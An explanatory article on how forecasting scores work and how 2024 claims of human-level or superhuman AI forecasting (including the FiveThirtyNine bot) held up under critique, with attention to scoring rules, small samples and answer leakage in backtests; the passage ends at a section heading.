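# Claims of superhuman AI forecasting and how they held up

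## How forecasts are scored and what "superhuman" can mean

AI forecasting uses computer programs to put probabilities on questions about the future, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing before a given date, whether a government will fall, or how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Most of these programs now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinary code around the model, called the scaffold, searches the news, repeats the question and averages the answers. Since early 2024, researchers and companies have claimed that these systems predict as well as skilled people, or better. The best-known claim, made in September 2024 about a bot named FiveThirtyNine, drew objections within days. By 2026, the best bots had come close to professional forecasters in contests on questions whose answers nobody yet knew.

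People competed at this kind of prediction before machines did, and claims about AI forecasting rely on the same websites and scores. On Metaculus, volunteers give probabilities for thousands of questions and build up a track record. Good Judgment Open is a similar site run by the company Good Judgment. Both need a score that covers many forecasts, because a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

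### The Brier score

The commonest such number carries the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Take a yes-or-no question, write p for the stated probability of yes, and write o for the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain scores 0 if always right and 1 if always wrong, while one who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Here are forecasts by three invented forecasters on five questions, with each squared error in brackets.

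| Question | Outcome | Anna | Boris | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% (0.04) | 95% (0.0025) | 50% (0.25) |
| 2 | No | 10% (0.01) | 5% (0.0025) | 50% (0.25) |
| 3 | No | 20% (0.04) | 5% (0.0025) | 50% (0.25) |
| 4 | Yes | 40% (0.36) | 95% (0.0025) | 50% (0.25) |
| 5 | No | 60% (0.36) | 95% (0.9025) | 50% (0.25) |
| Brier score | | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.250 |

Boris leaned the right way on four questions and Anna on only three. Anna still has the better score, because Boris's one mistake at 95% cost him more than all five of her errors together. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for yes and for no, so it comes out twice as large. Figures from different papers sometimes differ for no deeper reason than that.)

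### Why "accuracy" will not do

In everyday use, accuracy means how often a forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability above 50%, and by that measure Boris wins, 80% to 60%. But this measure ignores how confident the forecaster was. If Anna believes an event has a 70% chance, she expects to be right 70% of the time whether she says 51%, 70% or 99%, so this measure gives her no reason to report 70%. Someone deciding how much to spend on insurance would want to know her actual estimate.

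A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classifies accuracy as merely "proper", meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score but other forecasts may do equally well. In looser usage, "proper" means "strictly proper". Accuracy is not proper in that sense, as FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, remarked in its 2024 critique of papers in the field.

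The Brier score passes, and a line of algebra shows why. If the true chance of yes is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The other term, p(1 − p), is the irreducible error, which comes from chance and does not depend on the forecast.

"Accuracy" sometimes also means the average probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. This measure sounds more reasonable but is worse, because it rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die. A sensible forecaster believes the chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but saying 17% scores 0.72 on average, while saying 5% scores 0.80 and saying 0% scores 0.83. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes,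 shows more generally that anyone who wants to minimise the absolute difference between forecast and outcome should round every belief to 0 or 1. If developers tune a system on such a measure, it will learn to exaggerate its confidence.

### The logarithmic score and its offspring

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. It is also proper. On the die question, a forecast of 17% earns −0.45 on average, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%.

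The log and Brier scores diverge when forecasts are close to certain. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a log score of −4.6. At 99.9%, the same mistake scores −6.9, while a correct forecast scores less than 0.01 better than it would at 99%. The Brier score for the wrong forecast barely changes, going from 0.980 to 0.998. Metaculus prefers the log score because it separates forecasts more sharply below 10% and above 90%, where many of the rare and consequential events lie.

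A log score of −0.48 is hard to interpret by itself, so Metaculus reports comparisons. To calculate a forecaster's peer score on a question, Metaculus averages the differences between that forecaster's log score and everyone else's, then multiplies by 100. The peer scores on a question add up to zero. For its contests between bots and people, Metaculus then introduced the head-to-head score, which is a peer score with only two participants, either of which can be a person, a bot or a team. A score of zero means the two sides performed equally, and only questions that both answered count.

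Anna's average log score on the five questions is −0.48 and Boris's is −0.64, so her average head-to-head score against him is about +16. She loses to him on four of the five, by between 5 and 87 points, but gains 208 on the last. An average of +10 on yes-or-no questions means that a forecaster put about 1.1 times as much probability on what happened as their opponent did, as a geometric mean.

Metaculus normally averages a forecaster's score over the whole life of a question, so early forecasts and quick updates both count. In its bot contests, it uses a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast in place at one set time.

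These scores are noisier than most people expect. In 2024, one of Metaculus' own bots gave a 1% chance to a music award outcome that then happened. It lost 383 peer points on that question and ranked 40th on the bot leaderboard. The same bot ranked first in head-to-head scores against professional forecasters, who had not answered that question. Metaculus attributed the difference between the two rankings mostly to chance.

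### Scores from different questions do not compare

Because of the leftover term p(1 − p), a poor forecaster can get a better Brier score than a flawless one by answering more predictable questions. Suppose one site asks every day whether a fair coin will land heads. A flawless forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25. Suppose another site asks only about events that happen 2% of the time. A forecaster who says 10% on all of them overstates the risk fivefold but has an expected score of about 0.026, which is almost ten times better.

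Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Otherwise, differences in score can reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecasters. Their example is weather, which is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which rescale results so that a reference forecast (usually the historical average) gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. This helps, but skill scores are in general not proper, and they don't show whether outcomes in one set were more random than in another once the historical averages are known.

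A claim such as "our system scores 0.18 and superforecasters score 0.15" is meaningless unless both are known to have answered the same questions. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment was still making this objection in July 2026, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*.

### Which humans?

"Better than humans" leaves the humans unspecified. The usual candidates run roughly from easiest to hardest to beat:

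1. Saying 50% to everything. This is a floor more than a human standard. Saying the base rate is a better floor: if 30% of questions resolve yes, a constant 30% scores 0.21.
2. The public, meaning people who answer without any record of forecasting well.
3. An experienced individual who forecasts regularly.
4. A crowd forecast, such as the Metaculus Community Prediction.
5. Metaculus' Pro forecasters, usually as the median of a team.
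6. The median of a group of superforecasters.
7. The price on a liquid prediction market, where many traders stake money on the outcome.

The choice matters a lot even between adjacent items on this list. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the site's open Spring 2026 Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. Many of those people had answered only a few questions. Against the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle.

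The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, opened to the public in 2011. Five teams began, and thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions over four years, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). The team that outlasted the others, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, recruited 3,200 volunteers and called the top 2 percent superforecasters, according to the same article. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* points out that superforecasters typically stayed in the top group afterwards, although any such selection includes some people who were lucky. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes a growing body of research suggesting that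 forecasting skill is a stable trait. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team, now certifies new superforecasters and considers only people with at least 100 questions on its open site. Hatch says that the word does not simply mean "good at forecasting" and that Metaculus' Pros do not qualify for it.

Metaculus selects and pays Pro forecasters based on their records. In its answer to Hatch, Metaculus said that every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions, the median Pro has more than 900, and, by its own estimate, all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of the site's users. The exchange was about selection criteria, and neither side presented results from a direct contest between Pros and superforecasters. Ranking superforecasters above Pros is therefore a convention and could well be wrong.

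Crowds rank high on the list because averaging cancels errors. Suppose three people say 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The squared error of their mean forecast, 70%, is 0.09. The gap always equals the variance of the individual forecasts, so the mean forecast's squared error can never exceed the individuals' average. The person who said 90% beat the mean here, but somebody else will probably beat it on the next question, and few people stay ahead for long. This arithmetic does not hold exactly for the Community Prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus similarly attributes the crowd's advantage to less noise, less bias, and more frequent updates than most individuals manage.

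How much a small elite adds to this is less clear than the list suggests. FutureSearch cites average Brier scores of 0.146 for groups of superforecasters and 0.195 for everyone on Good Judgment Open, a large gap. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* cites a 2014 study by Mannes of 90 data sets in which select crowds beat whole crowds, though not by much and on a measure that is not proper. Markets also vary in accuracy. In a 2023 comparison on shared questions that FutureSearch mentions, Metaculus clearly beat Manifold, a prediction market where many questions attract few traders. Prices in busy markets are not purely human forecasts, because professional traders already use a lot of computing.

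### FutureSearch's bar

In a September 2024 critique of four papers, FutureSearch defined an AI forecaster as superhuman if it consistently outperforms the crowd forecast on a sufficiently large number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality platform, and as human-level if it does about as well as the crowd. The company disclosed an interest, since cheap superhuman bots would make much of its own work obsolete.

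The definition requires random selection so that a developer can't choose the questions on which the bot does best, and a good platform to exclude inactive markets that anyone could beat. The number of questions must be large because a small sample leaves the result too uncertain. With at most 47 questions' worth of comparison against Pros, Metaculus could place the true average head-to-head score of its leading bot only between −14 and +28. FutureSearch considered a stricter test, beating any human or any combination of humans, but set it aside as too hard to measure.

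A reader named kqr objected in the comments that the bar was unfairly high, because the crowd forecast is itself routinely superhuman. FiveThirtyNine's makers used the same premise to count rough parity with a crowd as superhuman "in a similar sense". FutureSearch replied that a few especially keen and able individuals perform at about the crowd's level, depending on the measure, so the bar should not be much lower. It added that the papers themselves had claimed to match or beat the crowd.

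The reply about the papers shows that the criticism isn't unfair to their authors, but it doesn't settle what "superhuman" should mean. The point about individuals is stronger. If some people do forecast as well as the crowd, a bot that only matches the crowd is no better than those people, and it would be odd to call it superhuman. Another commenter pointed out that the Community Prediction does well partly because it favours recent forecasts, and a bot that has just read the news shares that advantage without having better judgment. Comparing forecasts made at the same moment addresses most of this concern.

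### Backtests and live tests

Developers can test a forecaster with a backtest or a live test. A backtest, or retrodiction, uses questions that have already resolved, and the system is meant to have only the information available on some earlier date. Backtests are quick, and one run can cover hundreds of questions, but they are reliable only if no later information reaches the system through its training or the articles it retrieves. FutureSearch says such leakage is extremely hard to eliminate. In a live test, forecasts are recorded before anyone knows the outcome, so the answer cannot leak. Metaculus has run its bot tournaments this way since July 2024. In the first tournament, each question stayed open to the bots for 24 hours, during which bots and Pros could not see each other's forecasts. Live tests are slower and yield fewer comparisons. Metaculus counts about 100 questions per tournament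 that both the bots and the Pros answer.

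## The first papers claiming near-human accuracy, February to August 2024

Before FiveThirtyNine appeared in September 2024, three papers had reported that language models could forecast about as well as groups of people. The papers used GPT-4, GPT-4o and weaker models of the period, so the scores don't show how well current bots forecast. They are still worth examining because they reached similar-sounding conclusions from very different evidence, some of it much better than the rest.

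### News search added to GPT-4

The first and most thorough of the three came from UC Berkeley in February 2024. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, began by asking 14 language models for probabilities without giving them any news. Most did about as well as a constant 50%, or worse. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208 where the human crowd scored 0.149. The team suspected that the models lacked context and recent information, so it built a scaffold to supply them. The scaffold works in three steps:

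1. A model writes search queries, partly by splitting the question into smaller ones. For an election, it might search for campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. Two news services return articles from before the simulated forecast date. GPT-3.5 rates each article on its title and first 250 words, drops the weak ones and summarises the rest. The 15 most relevant summaries go to the next step.
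2. GPT-4 restates the question, lists arguments for yes and for no, weighs them, and checks its estimate for overconfidence and against base rates. A second version of GPT-4 does the same job without these instructions, because the team had trained it on worked examples. To get those, they generated 73,632 forecasts on older questions and kept the 13,253 that beat the crowd without straying more than 15 percentage points from it. The budget covered training on 6,000.
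3. Each version of GPT-4 gives three forecasts, and the system averages the six after trimming the extremes.

The team then backtested the system on 914 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. All opened after June 2023, by which time the models' training data had ended. To check for leakage, the team asked the two off-the-shelf GPT models about 20 events from mid-2023, and neither answered any of the questions correctly. The system forecast each question at up to five simulated dates, and the team compared its forecasts with the crowd's on the same dates.

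The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. It trailed the crowd on every platform with more than a handful of questions, including Metaculus (0.134 to 0.104), Polymarket (0.172 to 0.127) and Manifold (0.219 to 0.200). It beat the crowd only on INFER, which supplied four questions. Most of the improvement over plain GPT-4 came from searching the news. Without the specially trained model, the score worsened to 0.186, and without the news search as well, it worsened to 0.206. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, even when a question was close to resolving and the evidence had become decisive. The authors suspected that safety training had made the models cautious.

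The abstract adds that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". To find such settings, the researchers identified three conditions under which the system did comparatively well on a separate set of 840 older questions. They then applied the same conditions to the test questions.

| When the system forecasts | Share of forecasts | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 |
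| Only if the crowd is between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Only on the first three of the five dates | 66% | 0.185 | 0.161 |
| Only with at least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.143 |
| Only if all three conditions hold | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 |

On the older questions, when the crowd was uncertain, the system scored 0.199 to the crowd's 0.246 (lower is better). On the test questions, that lead shrank from 0.047 to 0.002. The drop shows why it is sound practice to pick conditions on one set of questions and test them on another.

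"Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models" defends selective forecasting on the ground that people in competitions also answer only the questions that suit them. But the crowd in this comparison had no such choice. The system's choice also depends on the crowd, since someone has to look up the human forecast to know whether the system should answer. The first condition, that the crowd's forecast lie between 30% and 70%, also excludes the questions on which the crowd was confident, where it earned its good overall score. A well-calibrated crowd that stays in that range can expect a Brier score between 0.21 and 0.25. The system's win, by 0.240 to 0.247, therefore comes on questions where neither side did much better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%.

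The margin is also narrow. Halawi and colleagues call it significant at "more than 1.5 standard errors", but the usual threshold is about two. They acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small, because the calculation treats repeated forecasts on one question as independent.

These conditions make more sense as a rule for when to combine the system's forecasts with the crowd's. An average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146 on the full test set, against 0.149 for the crowd alone. That gain is only about one standard error, but it suggests the system's forecasts contained some information that the crowd's lacked.

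FutureSearch called this by far the best of the four papers it reviewed, and objected mainly to the framing. "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models" calls a lead of more than 0.02 over a constant 50% a large margin, but says that a deficit of 0.03 against the crowd is close to matching it. That is a fair complaint about the abstract. The word "Approaching" in the title is easier to defend, because the system covered about 70% of the distance between a constant 50% and the crowd, while GPT-4 alone had covered about 40%. Some readers still read more into the result. When the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract, one commenter called the aggregate human success rate "a pretty low bar", although a crowd forecast is harder to beat than the forecasts of most people in the crowd.

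FutureSearch also criticized the system's search step, citing an example on page 25 of the paper that contains only YouTube links and tweets. FutureSearch appears to have misread the page, which shows a sample question about a SpaceX launch from the dataset. According to the caption, the links come from the question's background text and comments, so the system's search did not find them.

The paper showed that adding a scaffold with news search brought a language model's accuracy much closer to the crowd's on a large and varied set of questions, but the model was still clearly less accurate.

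### Twelve chatbots and a wide margin

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), from the same month, made a stronger claim on much less data. It concluded that a group of language models can "rival" the accuracy of a human crowd. Philip Tetlock, who had led the research on superforecasters, was one of its four authors.

"Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd" used 31 yes-or-no questions from a public Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 by the new year or whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza. Within 48 hours of each question's opening, 12 chatbots were each asked it three times, with a fixed prompt telling them to act as a superforecaster. The machine forecast was the median of all the answers, and the human forecast was the Metaculus median at about the same time.

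This was a live test, so no answers could leak and neither side could use later news. In both respects it was better designed than the tests in the other two papers.

The authors had preregistered three tests, meaning that they committed to them before seeing the data:

- The chatbots' median scored 0.20, significantly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% (p = 0.026).
- The human median scored 0.19, and the difference between humans and machines was not significant (p = 0.85).
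- The 12 models differed significantly from one another, mainly because one of them, Cohere's Coral, did very badly at 0.38.

The title rests on the second result, which is weak. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and 31 questions are too few to rule out a sizeable one. A 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from the chatbots being about 0.07 better than the humans to being about 0.09 worse. The study could not have detected a true deficit of 0.03, the size Halawi and colleagues found on 914 questions. It would take about 225 questions just for a gap of that size to equal two standard errors. The degrees of freedom indicate that the test treated the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated questions. Comparing them question by question would probably have removed some of the noise.

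The authors then added an equivalence test, which they had not preregistered. Such a test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, the largest difference one is prepared to ignore. They set the margin at half a standard deviation, conventionally a "medium" effect. Scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the margin was 0.081, and the data ruled out a larger difference.

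FutureSearch calculated that, with a margin of 0.081, a forecaster who says 50% to everything would count as equivalent to the human crowd. That takes no skill and scores 0.25, while the crowd's 0.19 plus the margin is 0.271. A forecaster who knows every answer in advance, and so scores 0, would count as equivalent to one who gives about 72% to everything that happens and 28% to everything that doesn't, since 0.28² is about 0.08. Superforecaster groups would also count as equivalent to everyone on Good Judgment Open, because the gap between them is only 0.049.

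In the test's defence, a constant forecast of 50% would probably have failed it. The test requires the whole range of uncertainty to fit inside the margin, and that forecast's score is too near the edge for this to happen with only 31 questions. With the same margin and a few hundred questions, the forecast would have passed, so the objection to the margin still stands.

FutureSearch added that the 0.081 margin is incompatible with the paper's finding that the chatbots beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.05. Strictly, both can be true, since a difference of 0.05 can be real and still be smaller than 0.081. But it is inconsistent to treat 0.05 as the difference between some skill and none while treating any difference under 0.081 as equal accuracy.

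Schoenegger and colleagues had already written in the July 2024 version, two months before this critique, that the bounds "are quite wide", though they did not change the title. They also thanked Lawrence Phillips and Peter Mühlbacher for helping them find a coding error in the equivalence test.

FutureSearch's other main criticism was that nine of the 12 chatbots had no internet access, so their median would usually miss recent developments. When the company tried the paper's prompt in ChatGPT, asking whether Israel and Hamas would make peace by the end of the year, GPT-4o didn't check whether they already had. This is a good reason to doubt that the chatbots were as good as the crowd, but it isn't a flaw in the test. The chatbots also had some context, because each prompt included the background that Metaculus had written for the question.

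The human crowd was also easier to match than the term suggests. The tournament drew 925 forecasters, but the comparison used their median from within a day or two of each question's opening. On 15 of the 31 questions, the forecasters could not yet see what the others thought. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) makes this point to explain why its own results are so different. It compared groups of language models with an active prediction market, in which traders react to news and to each other, and found the models well behind.

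The paper's 31 questions are too few to settle much. On them, GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the human crowd or the 12 chatbots together, which is a stronger result than the one in the title. But in 2023, Schoenegger and Park had found that GPT-4 did not significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% on tournament questions, and Halawi and colleagues found it far behind the crowd when it had no search.

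In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 were given the median human forecast and asked to reconsider their own. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median was more accurate than these revisions, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

In the remaining result, the first preregistered one, the median of the chatbots' forecasts was more accurate than a constant forecast of 50% on questions whose answers could not have leaked. The finding is modest, but it is the cleanest in any of the three papers.

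### Search agents against Manifold prices

The third paper, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, August 2024), describes a system built from agents, which are language models that alternate between reasoning and using a tool. A top-level agent plans the forecast and passes work to lower-level agents that search Google or run Python code. All the agents use GPT-4o. The researchers ran the system three times on each question and combined the answers.

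On 15 April 2024, the researchers collected Manifold questions that were due to resolve soon, along with their current market prices. The main text gives the resolution window as two weeks, while the appendix gives it as 16 April to 15 May. Filtering out vague and personal questions left 201.

The median of the three runs had a Brier score of 0.169, against 0.172 for the market. A single run scored 0.180, worse than the market. If scores varied about as much as in the Metaculus sample above, each of these averages has a standard error of around 0.01, several times the claimed lead. The claim of "superior accuracy" is based on 73.9% against the market's 73.8%, a lead smaller than the half a percentage point that one correct answer is worth on 201 questions. That accuracy figure also comes from the mean of the three runs, while the better Brier score comes from the median, whose accuracy was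 only 72.4%. The market was also better calibrated.

Even a well-supported tie with the market would have meant little, because the market was a weak baseline. FutureSearch thought many of these short-lived markets probably had few traders, and pointed to the earlier comparison in which Metaculus clearly beat Manifold. Hsieh and colleagues defend the market as a strong baseline by citing an article about the Metaculus crowd, a different group of people using a different method.

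They also re-ran the Halawi system with GPT-4o on the same 201 questions, and it scored 0.177, only 0.005 behind the market. The original system had trailed its five-platform crowd by 0.030 and the Manifold traders by 0.019. The newer model may explain part of the narrower gap. A less accurate market or leaked information could explain the rest, but the published figures don't separate these effects.

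Leakage is a real possibility because the models forecast later than the humans. The market prices date from 15 April, and FutureSearch noted that the researchers ran their models at some unspecified later date, when more information was available. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so unless the researchers had early access, they ran the system when most of the questions were at or past their resolution dates. To prevent leakage, they restricted Google to results from before 15 April, but FutureSearch describes this filter as unreliable. The revision of 31 October 2024, which came after the critique, still relies on the filter and keeps the claim of human-level forecasting in its title.

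The paper also includes a full transcript of the system forecasting whether the cryptocurrency ether would close above $3,700 on 30 April, which it did not. The system's searches return general pages about price history but no count of how often ether had closed that high. The system then assumes a base rate of 30%. It raises this to 35% for positive technological developments and regulation, and adds a third estimate of 40% "based on volatility patterns", while noting that it lacks precise modelling tools. It averages the three estimates and answers 35%.

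Plain GPT-4o, without search, also made up its numbers. It assumed how many days ether had spent above $3,700 in each year, derived a base rate of 8% and answered 10%, which turned out to be a much better forecast than the system's. One question can't show which method is better in general. But the paper presents the transcript as typical of its system's reasoning, and FutureSearch reasonably doubted that a system relying on invented base rates would outperform even half-decent human forecasters.

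The paper's firmest result is that the agents beat GPT-4o without search, 0.180 to 0.210 for a single run. But only the agents could search, so any answers that leaked through Google would have helped only them.

### The state of the evidence in September 2024

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) reported in June that models still struggled to predict events. Follow-up experiments suggested that the models tended to rate most events as unlikely, which earns a decent score on many datasets without any skill because most of the events in them don't happen. Hsieh and colleagues discounted the study because it used PaLM 2, a weaker Google model, and took its human forecasts from a market inside Google. The 12 chatbots in the Metaculus test showed the opposite tendency, giving an average probability of 57% to events of which 45% happened.

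After reviewing these papers, its own informal tests and early results from Metaculus' bot tournament, FutureSearch was fairly confident that AI systems could already forecast better than average people, and perhaps better than experienced forecasters. It thought it very unlikely that any of them came close to the crowd or to a forecaster in the top 2% on Metaculus. The three papers are mainly evidence about the comparison with the crowd, since none of them tested its system against individual people. In the fourth paper reviewed, Phan and colleagues made the boldest claim, for FiveThirtyNine, but Danny Halawi soon reported that its results did not hold up on a different set of questions.

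## The FiveThirtyNine claim of September 2024 and its critics

In the summer of 2024, the election forecaster Nate Silver said on the podcast *Conversations with Tyler* that AI would need "15 or 20" years to become superhuman at forecasting. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on AI risks, responded on 8 September. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced that they had already built such a forecaster and put it online for anyone to try. They named it FiveThirtyNine, after FiveThirtyEight, the site Silver founded.

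### The bot and its test

FiveThirtyNine consisted of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a web search and, by FutureSearch's count, two prompts. The Center had not trained it on forecasting, and it was much simpler than the system Halawi and colleagues had built at Berkeley.

FiveThirtyNine takes seconds to answer a user's question, such as whether Donald Trump will win the 2024 election. It prompts GPT-4o to behave like an AI that is superhuman at forecasting, and GPT-4o writes search queries for news and opinion articles. GPT-4o condenses the results into a list of key facts, gives reasons for and against, and weighs each reason by its strength. It then combines them into a tentative probability, allowing for the news media's bias toward negative and sensational stories. After a final sanity check, it gives its answer, which for Trump was 52%.

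The team backtested FiveThirtyNine on 177 Metaculus questions. They assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and chose questions that resolved later. They also limited the search to articles published before a set date, so that the bot would have no more information than the human forecasters had. FiveThirtyNine's accuracy was 87.7% ± 1.4, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd.

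Phan and colleagues concluded that the bot did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. They added that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine". They did not report a test against individual forecasters, so the claims that the bot beats experienced forecasters and that it is superhuman both depend on its tie with the crowd. If the bot does equal the crowd, it must beat most of the people in it, though people can disagree about whether that makes it "superhuman".

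A Twitter thread about the result drew more than half a million views in two days, according to FutureSearch. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wrote that AI forecasters would "soon automate most prediction markets". The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts* repeated the accuracy figures and the Center's own list of limitations, but none of the objections others were raising. It also called the Metaculus crowd "the experts", although anyone can join.

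### What 87.7% could mean

Phan and colleagues did not define "accuracy" in their announcement. The Center's post also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *AI forecasting bots incoming*, where a reader asked whether the figure came from a proper scoring rule. Another guessed that it was the average probability the bot had given to the actual outcomes. As the die example showed, that measure rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence.

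The other possibility is that the figures give the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. The crowd's 87.0% fits this reading, since it equals 154 right answers out of 177. The match is only weak evidence, because a percentage picked at random would fit some whole number of answers about one time in six. If this reading is right, the bot's lead of 0.7 percentage points is little more than one question.

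On either reading, the lead is half the reported margin of error of ±1.4 points, and that margin looks too small. If accuracy means the share of right answers, ordinary sampling error on 177 questions is about 2.5 points. The ±1.4 may instead measure how much the bot's answers varied between runs, since the team took five forecasts per question.

It is also hard to tell how much skill 87% required, because the announcement doesn't say what share of the 177 events happened. If most did not, a forecaster could achieve much of that accuracy by answering no to every question. The four-page technical report explained little about how the team chose the questions. Some criteria emerged only in comments on a Manifold market, and they seem to have included a minimum of 20 human forecasters per question.

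FutureSearch also objected that the bot overtook the crowd only after "some post-processing", presumably meaning the Platt scaling described in a section of the technical report. Platt scaling converts a probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by one constant, adds another and converts the result back to a probability. Developers use it to correct a model whose forecasts are consistently underconfident or overconfident. If the multiplier is 2 and the added constant is 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, one of 30% becomes 16%, and one of 50% stays the same.

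This is fine as long as the constants come from questions outside the test. But on the wrong measure, it can make a forecaster look better than it is. If events have a true 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% gives the actual outcome a probability of 58% on average. Stretching the forecast to 84% raises that average to 64%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing and the expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.23. An effect like this could easily produce a lead of 0.7 points.

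If accuracy meant the share of right answers, stretching alone would not change it, because stretching never moves a forecast across 50%. The added constant could move forecasts across 50%, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

FutureSearch suggested checking whether the bot would still win if the human forecasts were adjusted in the same way. That seems the right test. A crowd median is also often too close to 50%, because it combines the views of people who each hold only part of the information, so the adjustment might have helped the crowd as much as it helped the bot.

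### Halawi's rerun

The most damaging evidence came from Danny Halawi, the Berkeley paper's lead author. Within days of the announcement, he ran the Center's own code, including its prompts and search, on 324 other questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141.

By that result, FiveThirtyNine's score was about halfway between the crowd's and that of a constant 50% forecast. Its 0.054 gap from the crowd is too large to be bad luck, since it is more than four standard errors if scores on single questions varied about as much as they did for Schoenegger and colleagues.

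One reader of *AI forecasting bots incoming* found the numbers so bad that he wanted someone else to check them before he trusted the rerun. Another thought a score of 0.195 was not so bad compared with the 0.17 that Manifold advertises, but Manifold's score comes from different questions.

The request for a second check was reasonable, because Halawi had built a competing system and had published his result as a Twitter thread, without a paper. But he was repeating the Center's own kind of test, a backtest, and used the Center's search code. The bot lost even though any later news that slipped through the search would have helped it in this test too.

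The rerun doesn't show why the original result was better. The switch from accuracy to the Brier score may be part of the reason. The critics mostly suspected that the bot had seen some of the answers.

### Answers the bot may have seen

Halawi reported that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which was the subject of a Metaculus question. This example alone is not conclusive, because Johnson won the vote on 25 October 2023, and a model with training data through the end of that month would have this information and still fit the Center's description. Blogger Scott Alexander's column *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) mentions a clearer case, in which people on Manifold questioned the underlying model and found that it seemed to have information about an earthquake in November 2023.

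If the training data extended later than the team believed, the model could have answered some of the earliest of the 177 questions from memory, though how many is unknown. Halawi chose questions that opened after November to avoid this problem.

News articles were the other possible route. The LessWrong user habryka tried the Center's own example, whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024. In his first search, he looked up "Israel attack on Iran" on Google and limited the results to pages from before 1 October 2023. The top result was dated 11 August 2022, but its text included updates from 19 April 2024.

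He then read the bot's source code, which dated an article by first checking the web page's metadata for a publication time. This page's metadata also gave August 2022, so the bot would apparently have received the whole text, including the updates.

After a comment from another user on Manifold, habryka looked at the code again and confirmed that it did check for labels showing when a page had last changed. He guessed that such labels were unreliable, but he no longer claimed that nobody had tried. The leaked text could also well have led the bot to give the wrong answer with great confidence. On 19 April 2024, American officials told reporters that Israel had struck Iran, though Israel did not publicly confirm it. Phan and colleagues nevertheless report that the event "did not occur", so the answer presumably depended on how Metaculus had defined an attack.

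The example shows that a date filter can let through a page with news from 20 months after its stated date, but not how often this happened in the 177 searches. Habryka and others also worried about subtler leaks that date labels can't reveal. For instance, search engines may favour old articles whose predictions came true.

### Odd answers from the public demo

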